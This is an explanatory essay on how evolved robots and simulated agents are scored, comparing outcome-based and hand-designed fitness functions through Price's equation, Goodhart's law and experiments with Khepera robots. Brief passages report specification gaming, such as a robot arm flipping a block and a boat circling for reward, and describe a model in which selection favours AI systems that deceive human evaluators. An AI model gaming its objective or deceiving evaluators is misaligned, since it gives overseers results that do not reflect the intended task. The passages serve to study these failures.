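# Behaviour-Based and Hand-Designed Fitness Functions for Evolved Agents

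## How evolved agents are scored

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by imitating natural selection. It tests every candidate, copies the best, makes small random changes to the copies and tests them, often for hundreds of rounds. When the candidates are agents, which sense their surroundings and act on them, the algorithm can evolve the control program of a wheeled robot, the gait of a simulated animal or the animal's whole body. Work involving real robots is usually called evolutionary robotics, and work on creatures that exist only in simulation is often called artificial life.

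The fitness function is the rule that turns an agent's evaluation into a score, which determines whether the agent reproduces. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, observe that there is no known way to derive this rule from a description of the desired result. People write one from experience, test it, and revise it. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed the field's experiments with real robots and concluded that, for complex tasks, the fitness function is often what limits the quality of the evolved controller.

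The scoring rule can be written in two broad ways. Outcome-based fitness is computed only from the measured effects of what the agent did, such as how far a walking machine travelled or how many objects a collecting robot brought home. Some authors call this behaviour-based or behavioural fitness, which is confusing because others use the same name for nearly the opposite. Hand-designed fitness is built from terms for how the designer thinks the task should be done, such as moving straight or keeping clear of walls. A few experimenters instead use implicit fitness, in which they write no score and let survival and reproduction in a simulated world determine which agents leave descendants.

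### One generation

Floreano and Urzelai's task for the Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, illustrates the whole cycle. The robot starts in a rectangular arena with an unlit lamp at one end. It switches the lamp on by driving over a black patch of floor at the other end, and gains fitness for the time it spends on a grey patch beneath the lamp while the lamp is on.

Each robot starts as a genome, a string of bits. The computer translates the string into a controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. In this case, the controller is a network of twelve artificial neurons, ten fed by the robot's sensors and two that set the speeds of the wheels. In the encoding that Floreano and Urzelai recommend, five bits describe each neuron, so sixty bits describe the network. One bit sets whether the neuron's outgoing signals excite or inhibit, two select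 one of four rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with use, and two set how fast that happens. The genome doesn't encode the connection strengths, which start at small random values and change every tenth of a second while the robot drives.

The robot starts the trial at a random position, facing a random direction, and runs for 500 cycles of a tenth of a second each. Its score is the number of cycles it spends on the grey patch with the lamp on, divided by 500. A robot that never completes the sequence scores zero, and no robot can score one because travelling to the switch and back takes time. The formula has no terms for the switch, the walls or the route.

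After every member of the population has had its trial, the algorithm selects parents by their scores and produces the next generation from them. Crossover splices the genomes of two parents, and mutation flips bits at random. The details vary a good deal between laboratories. In *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, Wales, Wells and Meeden held tournaments in which a mutated copy of the winner replaced the loser, so only the order of the scores mattered. They did not use crossover. Nelson and colleagues found that much of the research used populations of 20 to 100 and that runs lasted 20 to 300 generations for most tasks. They reported 100 robots and 500 generations for the lamp task.

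The overview article *Evolutionary robotics* divides the evaluation of a single robot into four steps: translate the genome, put the robot in its environment, observe it as it acts, and compute a value from the observations. The fitness function belongs only to the last step, but the score depends on all four. A longer trial, a differently shaped arena or a faulty floor sensor would each change which robots reproduce. Here, "evaluator" means the test cases, the simulator if there is one, the measurement code and the fitness function together. The same overview warns that evolution in simulation may exploit features of the simplified model that the real machine lacks, so that a good score means little once the controller moves to hardware.

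### Fitness, reward and what the designer wanted

Fitness is different from reward, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent learns from reward during its lifetime, as in reinforcement learning, where a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Fitness only determines whether the agent reproduces. The agent need not receive its fitness score, and often could not use it, because the algorithm computes it after the trial ends.

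An evolved agent may have a fitness score with or without a reward signal. The lamp robots adapt during their trial using inherited rules that need no reward signal. Selection still favours fast adaptation because the score covers the whole trial, so a robot that takes half the trial to settle into useful behaviour has only the other half in which to score well. When the trial ends, the algorithm discards the robot's final connection strengths, and its offspring start from random ones. Floreano and Urzelai note that other researchers have combined evolution with ordinary reinforcement learning by evolving each agent's initial connection strengths.

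Neither quantity is the same as what the designer intended when writing the rule. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. In one example, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In another example, a boat in a racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, which was meant to guide it towards the finish. The boat learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks.

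Both of these agents learned from reward, but a population evolved on the same measures could exploit the same loopholes. The two cases also give a first reason to doubt that either style of scoring is safe. The green blocks reflect a designer's idea of how to get round the course. The height of the red block is a measured result that doesn't specify how to move the arm, but it still failed because it differed slightly from the result wanted.

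Whether an unexpected solution is a loophole or a discovery depends on what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a surprising and effective play by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, and say they know of no objective way to tell the two ends apart. Someone testing a learning algorithm may even be pleased by the flipped block, since the algorithm did maximise the reward it was given.

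### What selection moves

Selection acts on whole agents, so it passes on whatever traits the high scorers happen to have. A little mathematics from evolutionary biology describes this exactly.

A designer who wants simulated creatures to walk might score them by the distance they cover in metres. In a hypothetical population of four, creatures A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 2 and 4 metres tall. Only A can walk, and it covers one metre. The others start upright and topple, each covering its own height, as some of the creatures that Karl Sims bred in simulation in the 1990s did. The scores are therefore 1, 1, 2 and 4. Each creature then leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and the offspring are exact copies.

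George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s, found an equation for what happens to the average of any trait from one generation to the next. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, it reduces to this:

change in mean trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ mean fitness

The covariance of fitness and a trait is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive when creatures with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. For height, the products are 1, 1, 4 and 16, with a mean of 5.5. Mean fitness and mean height are both 2, so the covariance is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. Dividing by mean fitness gives 0.75, so mean height rises from 2 to 2.75 metres. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result. A and B have one each, C has two and D has four, and the heights of these eight offspring add up to 22 metres, a mean of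 2.75.

Walking can also be treated as a trait, with a value of 1 for A and 0 for the rest. The mean of the products is 0.25 and the product of the means is 0.5, so the covariance is −0.25 and the change is −0.125, which lowers the share of walkers from 0.25 to 0.125. After another round on the same terms, mean height is about 3.36 metres and fewer than one creature in twenty can walk.

Height rose because it covaried with the score, even though the designer never mentioned it. Price's equation applies in the same way to any other heritable trait. If D alone were blue, half of the next generation would be blue. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against trait. Selection therefore cannot change the average of a trait if the trait does not vary or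 the slope is zero. The cause of the slope does not affect the result for that generation.

The equation also applies to fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, which is never negative, so without mutation the mean score cannot fall. Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930. In the example, the mean score rises from 2 to 2.75 while the walkers are dying out, and a designer who watched only the score would think the run was going well. If all the scores are equal, the covariance is zero for every trait and selection favours none of them. When every agent in the first generation scores zero, experimenters call this the bootstrap problem.

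The full equation has a second term for systematic differences between parents and offspring, which includes the effect of mutation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that most biological mutations lower fitness, so this term usually works against selection. A population can do better on a broad plateau of moderate fitness than on a narrow high peak, because most mutated offspring fall off the peak. Gardner adds that the equation is an identity, not a forecast. The covariance has to be recalculated each generation. The equation also counts actual offspring, so it follows the written score exactly only where offspring are proportional to score, as they are here. In a tournament, a trait has to covary with winning to be selected.

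Harris reviews the equation as background to a very different case, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide which lines receive computing power. Because such successors may have little in common with their parents, he replaces the biological model with a one-way walk through a branching tree of possible programs. The long-run outcome then depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, and fitness need not rise without further assumptions. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection raises both ability and deception. In this simplified model, the systems do not communicate or adapt to the people who select them. Harris suggests that basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgement could reduce the risk of deception. Such criteria remove the chance to fool a judge, but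 they may still measure the wrong thing. The toppling creatures, for example, meet a criterion as objective as distance in metres.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the popular wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among ordinary animals, distance covered is a fair sign of an ability to walk, but it stops being one once they are bred for distance.

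*Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two fit the present case best. Regressional failure occurs when a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selection favours some agents that score highly for other reasons. Extremal failure occurs when hard selection pushes the population to extremes, such as bodies four metres tall, where the old correlation never held. It is harder to predict because evidence from normal bodies is a poor guide to what happens at those extremes.

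The damage from optimising a flawed measure depends on the measure's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which describes how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They found that the dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation does occur. For fitness functions, this suggests that a score's average accuracy matters less than the most an agent could gain from its errors, which for a creature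 that topples is limited only by how tall it can grow.

### Three ways of sorting fitness functions

Researchers have drawn up several classifications of scores, and three of them bear on the contrast between outcomes and hand-designed terms.

Floreano and Urzelai proposed a "Fitness Space" with three dimensions, one of which runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score measures how the controller works internally, while a behavioural score measures the effects of what the robot does. An early project on a six-legged walker used a functional score based on the frequency and amplitude of the controller's oscillations, which requires the designer to know what rhythm produces walking. Distance covered in a given time is a behavioural score. Functional scoring can produce behaviour close to what the designer has in mind, but it would not detect a worn wheel that makes the robot veer.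 Behavioural scoring lets evolution compensate for the wheel, but the robot may end up crawling when the designer hoped it would walk.

The external–internal dimension describes whether an agent can take the measurement itself. A robot can read its own battery level or bump sensor, so these measurements are internal. Its exact distance from a wall is external because measuring it requires an outside observer or a positioning system. The difference matters little in simulation, where the programmer has access to everything, but external measurements are much harder to obtain when evolution has to continue on a physical robot. The explicit–implicit dimension measures how many constraints a person has imposed, and the number of components in the fitness formula is a rough guide to this. Simulated ecosystems in which an organism reproduces once its energy passes a threshold are at the implicit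 end.

Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the dimensions with two hypothetical scores for a legged robot. The scores are built from four quantities: *a*, how well the leg controller's oscillation frequency matches the desired pattern; *b*, the distance covered; *c*, motor activity; and *d*, the state of a bump sensor under the belly, which is high when the belly is off the floor.

f1 = 2*a* + *b* × *d*

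f2 = *c* + *d*

The score f1 rewards the prescribed rhythm twice and adds distance, provided that the robot does not drag itself along. It might produce an efficient gait, but its several constraints may require more generations and a larger population, and someone has to measure the distance from outside the robot. The score f2 rewards active motors and a raised belly. It needs no outside equipment and works without requiring a model of the robot's mechanics. Its inventors acknowledge that it may also produce robots that move without travelling, and they rank it as more behavioural, internal and implicit than f1.

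Nelson and colleagues group fitness functions into seven classes, ordered by how much the designer must already know about the solution. They chose this criterion because any prior knowledge built into the score is a part of the solution that evolution did not have to discover.

| Class in the survey | What earns a score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching recorded inputs to known correct outputs | Very high |
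| Behavioral | Acting in ways the designer expects to work | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability first, then harder ones as the formula changes | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Full or partial completion of the task, often with terms for how to act | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same formula in ever harder surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Results against other robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
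| Aggregate | Final success or failure alone | Very low |

The differences between classes can be small, as with a robot that has to find a lamp. If the robot is scored only on whether it arrives, the score is aggregate. Adding a term for time spent facing the lamp makes the score tailored. A term for how near the robot got also makes it tailored, although it looks like a plain measurement, because it assumes that nearer is better, which can be false in a building full of corridors. A score in the survey's "behavioral" class might reward a robot meant to avoid obstacles for turning when its front sensors fire. According to the survey, such a robot is, strictly, evolving to turn when its front sensors fire, and the designer hopes that this will lead it to avoid obstacles.

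Wales and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an agent can be scored, and they wrote a score for each to guide a simulated Khepera robot through labyrinths. The sensory-state score rewarded equal infra-red readings on the robot's two sides, taken as a sign that it was in the middle of the passage. They multiplied this by speed and straightness and subtracted a penalty for collisions. The behavioural-expression score dropped the centring term and kept the rest. The task-achievement score was the percentage of floor cells the robot visited. They argue that the lower the level, the more complicated the formula has to be and the simpler the training environment, because a high-level score depends on the environment for the detail.

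### The two meanings of "behavioral"

These papers define "behavioural" fitness differently, so readers can easily mistake a claim for its reverse. Floreano and Urzelai use the term for fitness that measures the effects of behaviour, and their standard example is distance covered. Nelson and colleagues use it for fitness made up of the designer's terms for how the robot should behave. They call a score of distance alone aggregate, which is at the opposite end of their scale. Floreano and Urzelai call the lamp experiment's score completely behavioural, but the survey by Nelson and colleagues classes it as tailored, probably because it rewards each moment spent under the lamp. A strictly aggregate score would record only whether the robot got there.

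The formula f2 raises another problem. Floreano and Urzelai count motor activity and a raised belly as behavioural because they are effects of what the robot does. But they are also a designer's guess at what walking involves, and neither is the desired outcome, which is travel. If we separate outcomes from hand-designed terms, f2 is entirely hand-designed, while f1, which they rank as less behavioural, contains the only outcome term in either formula. The plain names avoid these problems. The table matches them only roughly to the three schemes, because the schemes were built for different purposes.

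| Plain name | What the score measures | Floreano and Urzelai | Nelson and colleagues | Wales and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Inner workings of the controller | Functional | Closest to behavioral | No counterpart |
| Hand-designed | Sensor readings held in a chosen range | Behavioural, internal | Behavioral | Sensory state |
| Hand-designed | Manner of moving | Behavioural | Behavioral | Behavioural expression |
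| Mixed | Result plus manner | Depends on the terms; more explicit | Tailored | No counterpart |
| Outcome-based | Result alone | Behavioural; less explicit | Aggregate, sometimes tailored | Task achievement |
| Implicit | No written score | Implicit end of the scale | No class | No counterpart |

The survey's incremental and competitive classes have no row because "incremental" describes how the task changes during the run and "competitive" describes who the opponent is. A competitive score may be purely outcome-based, as when robots earn fitness for games won.

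The rows are points on a scale, and the same score can belong in different rows depending on the task. Nelson and colleagues count the speed of an indoor blimp as an aggregate score if the task is to move. If the task were to reach a particular corner of the room, rewarding speed would be a hint about how to get there. Choosing an outcome also takes knowledge, because someone has to decide that distance matters, whether to measure it along the path or in a straight line from the start, and how long the trial lasts. In one experiment in the survey, researchers evolved robots made of Lego parts and hobby motors and scored them only on distance, but let each robot settle before measuring so that they wouldn't select bodies that moved only by falling. Nelson and colleagues judged that this precaution made the score slightly tailored.

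## Fitness functions designed by hand

To write a fitness function by hand, a designer lists the features a good solution should have, finds a way to measure each one, and combines the measurements into a single number. If the evolved robots do something useless, the designer changes a term and starts again.

Formulas with hand-designed terms, alone or combined with measures of results, make up by far the largest group in the survey by Nelson and colleagues. Some published formulas contain what look like fixes. Capi and Doya (2005), for example, scored a robot for reaching three places in the right order, and added a rule that gave −30 points to any robot that only spun on the spot. But papers leave out most of the revision. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, admit that much of the field's past work concealed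 how laborious it was to find a formula that worked.

### The navigation function

The classic example comes from Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. They evolved a controller on a real Khepera, the small wheeled robot of the lamp experiment, and wanted it to drive round a looped corridor without hitting the walls. The loop measured about 80 by 50 centimetres on the outside, and the corridor was 8 to 12 centimetres wide. The score was the average, over the robot's trial, of

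Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, ignoring direction. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, so it is largest when the wheels turn in opposite directions. The quantity i is the highest proximity sensor reading, which rises as the robot nears a wall. All three range from 0 to 1 and come from the robot's own wheels and sensors.

Each factor penalises a behaviour that the other two would reward. Without V, a robot parked in the open would score almost 1. Without the straightness factor, a robot could score just as well by spinning on the spot at full speed, far from any wall. Without the last factor, a robot could score well by driving straight into a wall and staying there with its wheels slipping.

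The square root matters too, because it penalises small differences between the wheels heavily. If Δv is 0.04, the robot loses a fifth of its score. The survey reports that in later work Matellán and colleagues (1998) used the plain difference and Lund and Miglino (1996) squared it. The same Δv would then lower the score by 4 per cent and by less than 0.2 per cent, respectively. Both groups also reported robots that drove around without collisions, so a wide range of penalties seems to work for this task, although none of these researchers compared them on the same robot.

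Ziegler and Banzhaf (2001) went further and kept only the difference between the wheel speeds. A parked robot would get a perfect score under that formula, yet their robots evolved to drive and avoid obstacles over 160 generations. Something outside the formula must have kept them moving, perhaps the kind of controller being evolved or a detail that the survey left out when it condensed the formula.

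Floreano and Mondada used a population of 80. Each robot drove for 80 steps of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds, and the wheels then turned at random for five seconds so that its final position would not help or hurt the next robot. A generation took about 39 minutes. At first most robots spun in place, and the best ones crept forward at about 2 millimetres per second and avoided the walls mainly by luck. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smoothly and could complete laps without touching anything, and after that only their speed improved.

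The robot never reached its maximum speed of 80 millimetres per second. The best robots peaked at 48, even when the experimenters let the run continue to 200 generations. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the 300 milliseconds between sensor readings. At full speed the robot would travel 24 millimetres between readings, and parts of the corridor left it only 25 millimetres to spare.

The formula also left the direction of travel open, since it scores driving forwards and backwards equally. In every run, the robots evolved to drive with the side carrying six of their eight sensors in front. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. Floreano and Mondada therefore describe the experimenter's role as small, while Nelson and colleagues place the same function among those containing a high degree of prior knowledge. The disagreement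 is partly about what to count as the experimenter's contribution. The cruising speed and direction of travel emerged through evolution, but the designers had already decided that good navigation meant driving fast, straight and clear of the walls.

### Sums, products and weights

The rule for combining the terms is itself a specification, because it can change which robot wins even when the measurements stay the same. Suppose robot A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for clearance, its distance from obstacles, and robot B scores 0.5 for both. If the designer adds the terms with equal weights of 0.5, the robots tie at 0.5. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for clearance, A wins by 0.58 to 0.50. If the designer multiplies the terms instead, B wins by 0.25 to 0.09.

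A weighted sum fixes how much of one quantity makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on clearance, a gain of 0.2 in speed offsets a loss of 0.3 in clearance, however close to the wall the robot already is. In Simões and Barone (2004), robots gained 10 points for each second of forward movement and lost 10 for each collision while driving forward, so one collision cancelled out one second of driving. Whether that penalty is sensible depends on the robot and what it hits.

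In a product, the rate at which one factor trades off against another depends on the robot's values for them. A factor near zero makes the whole score low, and for a given sum of factors, the product is highest when they are equal. Recording speed in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies every robot's product by ten, which doesn't change their ranking, whereas in a sum it makes speed count ten times as much. The designer still has to choose how sharply each factor falls, as the square root in the navigation function shows. Products can also cause the bootstrap problem, in which every robot in the first generation scores zero because each has a zero in one factor.

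A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise whatever the weights are. Suppose a robot C scores 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for clearance, and B now scores only 0.45 on each. With equal weights, A and C get 0.5 and B gets 0.45. More weight on speed helps A and more weight on clearance helps C, but B always gets 0.45, so it can never win, even though it is the only one of the three that is passable at both. Trianni and López-Ibáñez think this may not matter much for robots in practice, because a weighted sum can often find the best available compromises.

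The designer also has to decide when to combine the terms. A robot that spends half its trial driving at full speed with its side against a wall and the other half standing still in the open averages 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for clearance. Multiplying these averages gives 0.25, the same as the original robot B, but multiplying at every step and then averaging gives zero, because one of the factors is always zero. The navigation function multiplies at every step, so a robot has to be fast and clear of the walls at the same time.

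### What hand design buys and what it costs

The main benefit of a hand-designed fitness function is that it guides selection from the first generation. A robot that creeps forward scores higher than one that spins, long before either could complete a lap. Some designers extend this guidance by changing the formula during the run.

Hand-designed terms also allow short trials. At 48 millimetres per second, the Khepera covers about 1.15 metres in a 24-second trial, and a lap of the corridor is roughly two metres. If fitness had been the number of completed laps, even the best robots of the final generation would have scored zero unless the experimenters had lengthened the trials. Nelson and colleagues describe two projects, one with robots that chase each other and one with a robot that pushes a ball, in which researchers scored only the result and averaged several trials per robot to compensate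 for the weak signal.

It is uncertain whether a more detailed fitness function reduces the total number of evaluations. Gomi and Ide (1998) evolved gaits for a legged robot using a fitness function that multiplied four terms, covering its strides, motor current, balance and how often its belly touched the floor. They obtained efficient gaits within fifty generations. Earon and colleagues (2000) scored a six-legged robot only on the distance it walked on a treadmill and had working gaits after 23 generations. The robots and controllers differed, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that the more elaborate function saved time.

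The behaviour is also easier to predict, and sometimes evolution has little left to discover. Jakobi (1998) scored an eight-legged robot by a different rule for each situation: walk forward when nothing is near, turn one way for an obstacle on the left and the other way for one on the right, and back off when the bumper touches something. Nelson and colleagues say that the experimenter had in effect "programmed in a roundabout way" a solution he already knew. Evolution still took 3,500 generations, ten to a hundred times the usual number, though few others had tried to evolve control for eight legs.

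Despite these benefits, finding the right weights takes work. Trianni and López-Ibáñez rebuilt the navigation task in simulation with a different robot and a looping maze that had both wide and narrow corners. They merged speed and straightness into one term, kept clearance as the other, and ran evolution twenty times for each way of combining them. When the speed term had a weight of 0.2 in a weighted sum, the robots mostly kept away from the walls and did little else. At 0.6 and 0.8, they mostly drove fast and failed to avoid obstacles. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 produced robots that scored well on both terms, but a designer could not have known that beforehand from the task.

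The failures at 0.2 and 0.8 are local optima, positions from which every small change lowers the score even though a better solution exists further away. A formula with several terms tends to create them, because a robot can often do well on one term by giving up on another. In a population of robots that sit safely in the open, a mutant that starts to drive will probably hit something before it learns to steer.

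The product avoided both problems, but robots evolved on it still failed at navigation. They drove fast, kept their distance, and turned quickly on the spot at corners. They always turned the same way, which is fast because the controller doesn't need to work out where the corridor goes. But the maze bent both left and right, so the robots got trapped in parts of it and visited less than 20 per cent of it. Floreano and Mondada's robots had completed laps on nearly the same formula, although neither formula rewarded progress through the maze. The later experiment changed the robot, the maze, the controller and the penalty for turning, so it is hard to say which change made the difference.

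A term can also exclude something useful that the designer hadn't thought of. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada lifted some of the constraints of their first experiment. The formula that Nelson and colleagues give for this work rewards only speed and clearance, with no straightness factor. The robot had a simulated battery that ran down, and a light marked a charging area beside a wall. Recharging let the robot keep moving for longer, but staying at the charger lowered its score because it was near the wall. The evolved robots periodically returned to the charger and then left again.

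Adding more terms does not protect against loopholes either, as Wales and colleagues found with their sensory-state function. Part of the difficulty is that the terms serve different purposes. In *Beyond black-box optimization* (2014), Doncieux and Mouret distinguish "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which only help the search to find one. The robot's owner may want it to keep clear of the walls, while rewarding it for driving straight probably just helps the search. Once the designer combines both terms into a single number, the reward for driving straight affects selection until the last generation, even if by then the best robots would do better without it.

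### Keeping the objectives apart

Multi-objective selection addresses the weighting problem by treating each term as a separate objective. One robot *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The robots that no other robot dominates form the Pareto front. Pareto ranking gives these robots the first rank, sets them aside, gives the second rank to the undominated robots among the rest, and so on.

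| Robot | Speed | Clearance | Rank | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | None |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | B |
| E | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2 | A |
| F | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | B and D |

Robots with a better rank get to reproduce first. Among robots of equal rank, many algorithms prefer those with few neighbours on the front, so that the population spreads out along it. The designer then picks a compromise from the finished front.

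Trianni and López-Ibáñez used a related method based on hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of robots dominates. With two objectives, this is an area. Robot B dominates every pair of scores in the square from 0 to 0.5, and A, B and C together cover an area of 0.33. Researchers commonly credit each robot with the area that no other robot covers, which is 0.16 for B and 0.04 each for A and C. D, E and F add no area, and neither would a second copy of B, so the method favours robots that are good and different from the others.

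In the maze, the same two terms that had failed as a sum and as a product now produced four kinds of robot. Some drove fast and hit things, some stayed clear of the walls but went nowhere, and some made the quick one-way turns already described. The fourth kind followed the nearest wall at a steady distance and was slower, but explored the maze very well. The weighted sums produced this kind only occasionally, and the product never did.

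The experimenters identified the wall-followers as the best by an outcome measure, how much of the maze each robot covered. They had left coverage out of the evolutionary score because they wanted a score that would work on a real robot, and a real robot of this kind can't measure its own position. So part of the advantage came from applying an outcome measure after evolution had finished, to candidates varied enough for the choice to matter.

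The product did slightly better if the aim was to be fast and clear of walls at once, because it directed the whole search at that combination. Trianni and López-Ibáñez accept that a single score is stronger when a good one is available. They expect the gap to close over more generations but did not test this. They also cite an earlier comparison by Capi (2007), using robots that had to guard a companion and collect objects. Capi found no significant difference in performance between multi-objective selection and a series of weighted sums, although running the whole series took more computing.

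Multi-objective selection had a clearer advantage when ten simulated robots had to travel as a flock. One objective measured how far the centre of the group moved, and the other measured how close the robots were to that centre at the end. Weighting the two equally, the obvious choice without prior knowledge, gave poor results because the population tended to settle on tight groups that stayed in place. Some runs ended this way even when movement had 0.8 of the weight. Multi-objective selection found groups with reasonably good movement and cohesion in every run.

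In the third experiment, six robots had to switch off eighteen beacons, and a beacon went off only when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at once. The main objective measured an outcome, the fraction of beacons switched off. The experimenters added a hand-designed objective, the share of beacons that each robot visited. When a beacon needed two robots, adding this objective made no substantial difference. When it needed three, most runs with only the outcome objective made no progress because no group ever switched off a beacon, while runs with both objectives produced good controllers every time.

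Rewarding robots for visiting beacons helps early in the run but later conflicts with the task, because a robot has to stop and wait for its partners. A weighted sum would keep rewarding robots for moving on. If visits are a separate objective, selection can use them early on, and the designer can ignore them when choosing the final controller.

The designer still has to choose the objectives and decide how to measure them. Barlow and colleagues (2005) evolved a flight controller to find and circle a beacon using four objectives, including level flight and the avoidance of sharp turns. Nelson and colleagues point out that choosing these objectives already required considerable knowledge of the solution. When there are many conflicting objectives, few robots dominate any others, so ranking separates them poorly and the designer is left with a long list of candidates. Trianni and López-Ibáñez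 answer that choosing from a Pareto front is still easier than guessing weights, because the designer can see the trade-offs.

Selection also remains unaffected by anything the objectives do not measure. The wall-followers survived in the maze because they scored well for clearance. A robot that explored the whole maze slowly and brushed the walls would have ranked below the ones that got trapped.

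## The argument for scoring outcomes

The basic argument for outcome-based fitness is that a designer who wants a result should select for that result. If the maze experiment had scored the share of the maze covered, a slow robot that explored everything would have beaten the trapped ones. Supporters also claim that an outcome score has fewer parts to get wrong, does not presuppose a solution, lets evolution use the agent's real body and surroundings, and remains meaningful when a part wears out. One can accept some of these claims without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

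### The light-switching experiment

Floreano and Urzelai's lamp task uses an outcome score, the share of 500 cycles that the robot spends on the grey patch with the lamp on. A robot that needs 200 cycles to reach the switch and drive back has at most 300 left, so it cannot score more than 0.6. A robot scores 0 if it never moves, if it switches on the lamp but never reaches the patch, or if it parks on the patch and leaves the lamp off.

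The robot had infrared sensors for nearby objects and ambient light, and a small camera with 64 light receptors. A black stripe on the wall marked the switch. A sensor under the robot read the colour of the floor, but its readings went only to the computer that operated the lamp and kept the score. The controller therefore had no direct signal that the robot had found the switch or was earning fitness.

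Floreano and Urzelai used populations of 100 robots, in which the best 20 each left five copies, and repeated each run ten times. They compared their adaptive encoding, which specifies only how connections change, with several others. The conventional encoding specifies the connection strengths, which then stay fixed.

| Encoding | What the genome sets | Best fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, by neuron | Rules for changing the connections | About 0.6 |
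| Fixed, by connection | A strength for each of 144 connections | About 0.5 |
| Fixed, by neuron | One strength for all connections into a neuron | 0 throughout |
| Noisy, by connection or by neuron | Strengths, plus a range of random variation | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The adaptive controllers passed 0.5 after about 40 generations, while the fixed ones took more than 100. These runs lasted 200 generations. Nelson and colleagues give 500 generations for the task, but that figure matches only a later experiment in the same article, in which the choice between adaptive and fixed encoding could evolve too.

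An adaptive robot drove fairly straight to the switch, then changed its behaviour and headed for the lamp. A fixed robot drove in loops around the arena and eventually passed over both patches. Over ten tests from different starting points, the adaptive robot averaged 0.499 and the fixed robot averaged 0.302.

Floreano and Urzelai then moved evolved controllers to the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and longer-range sensors. An adaptive controller averaged 0.322 on the new robot, while a fixed one averaged 0.071. The fixed controllers spiralled without reacting to the stripe or the lamp, and several got stuck against the walls. The article is inconsistent about whether the transferred controllers had evolved on a real Khepera or in a simulation of one.

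The experiments varied the genetic encoding and kept the fitness function the same, so this result is not evidence that scoring outcomes produces robust robots. Floreano and Urzelai had nothing to compare the outcome score with, because they evolved no robots for this task on a hand-designed score. The fixed controllers that failed on the Koala had evolved under the same formula, which if anything shows that an outcome score does not guarantee robustness.

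### Fewer parts to get wrong

The lamp formula is a count divided by a constant, so its designer doesn't have to choose weights, a penalty curve, or whether to add or multiply terms. Floreano and Urzelai argue that each extra component adds such choices, and that a formula with many components is more likely to trap the population at a local optimum or prevent it from improving at the start. The weighted sums in the maze experiment support the point about weights.

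The lamp formula is short partly because of how the arena is built. The lamp comes on only after the robot crosses the black patch, so the formula doesn't need to specify the order of events. The length of the trial also affects the score. If Floreano and Urzelai had stopped each trial after 150 cycles, the robot that needs 200 would have scored zero. The designer makes these choices outside the formula and can get any of them wrong.

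Each term also matters more when a fitness function has fewer of them. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block had a reward based on essentially one measurement, and that measurement failed. A short formula is easier to inspect, but it has no other terms that might offset a mistake.

An outcome can also be harder to measure than a manner of moving. Zykov and colleagues (2004) used an overhead camera to score walking robots on distance. Floreano and Urzelai needed laser beacons above the arena and a receiver on the Koala robot to operate the lamp and compute the score. The claim that scoring outcomes is simple therefore holds more clearly for the formula than for the whole evaluator.

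### No solution assumed in advance

Nelson and colleagues argue that for truly complex behaviour, hand-designed and incremental fitness functions mainly optimise strategies that people have already thought of. They hope evolution will eventually produce robots for places and tasthat people don't understand well enough to program for. A fitness function that requires its author to know what good behaviour looks like would be of little use there.

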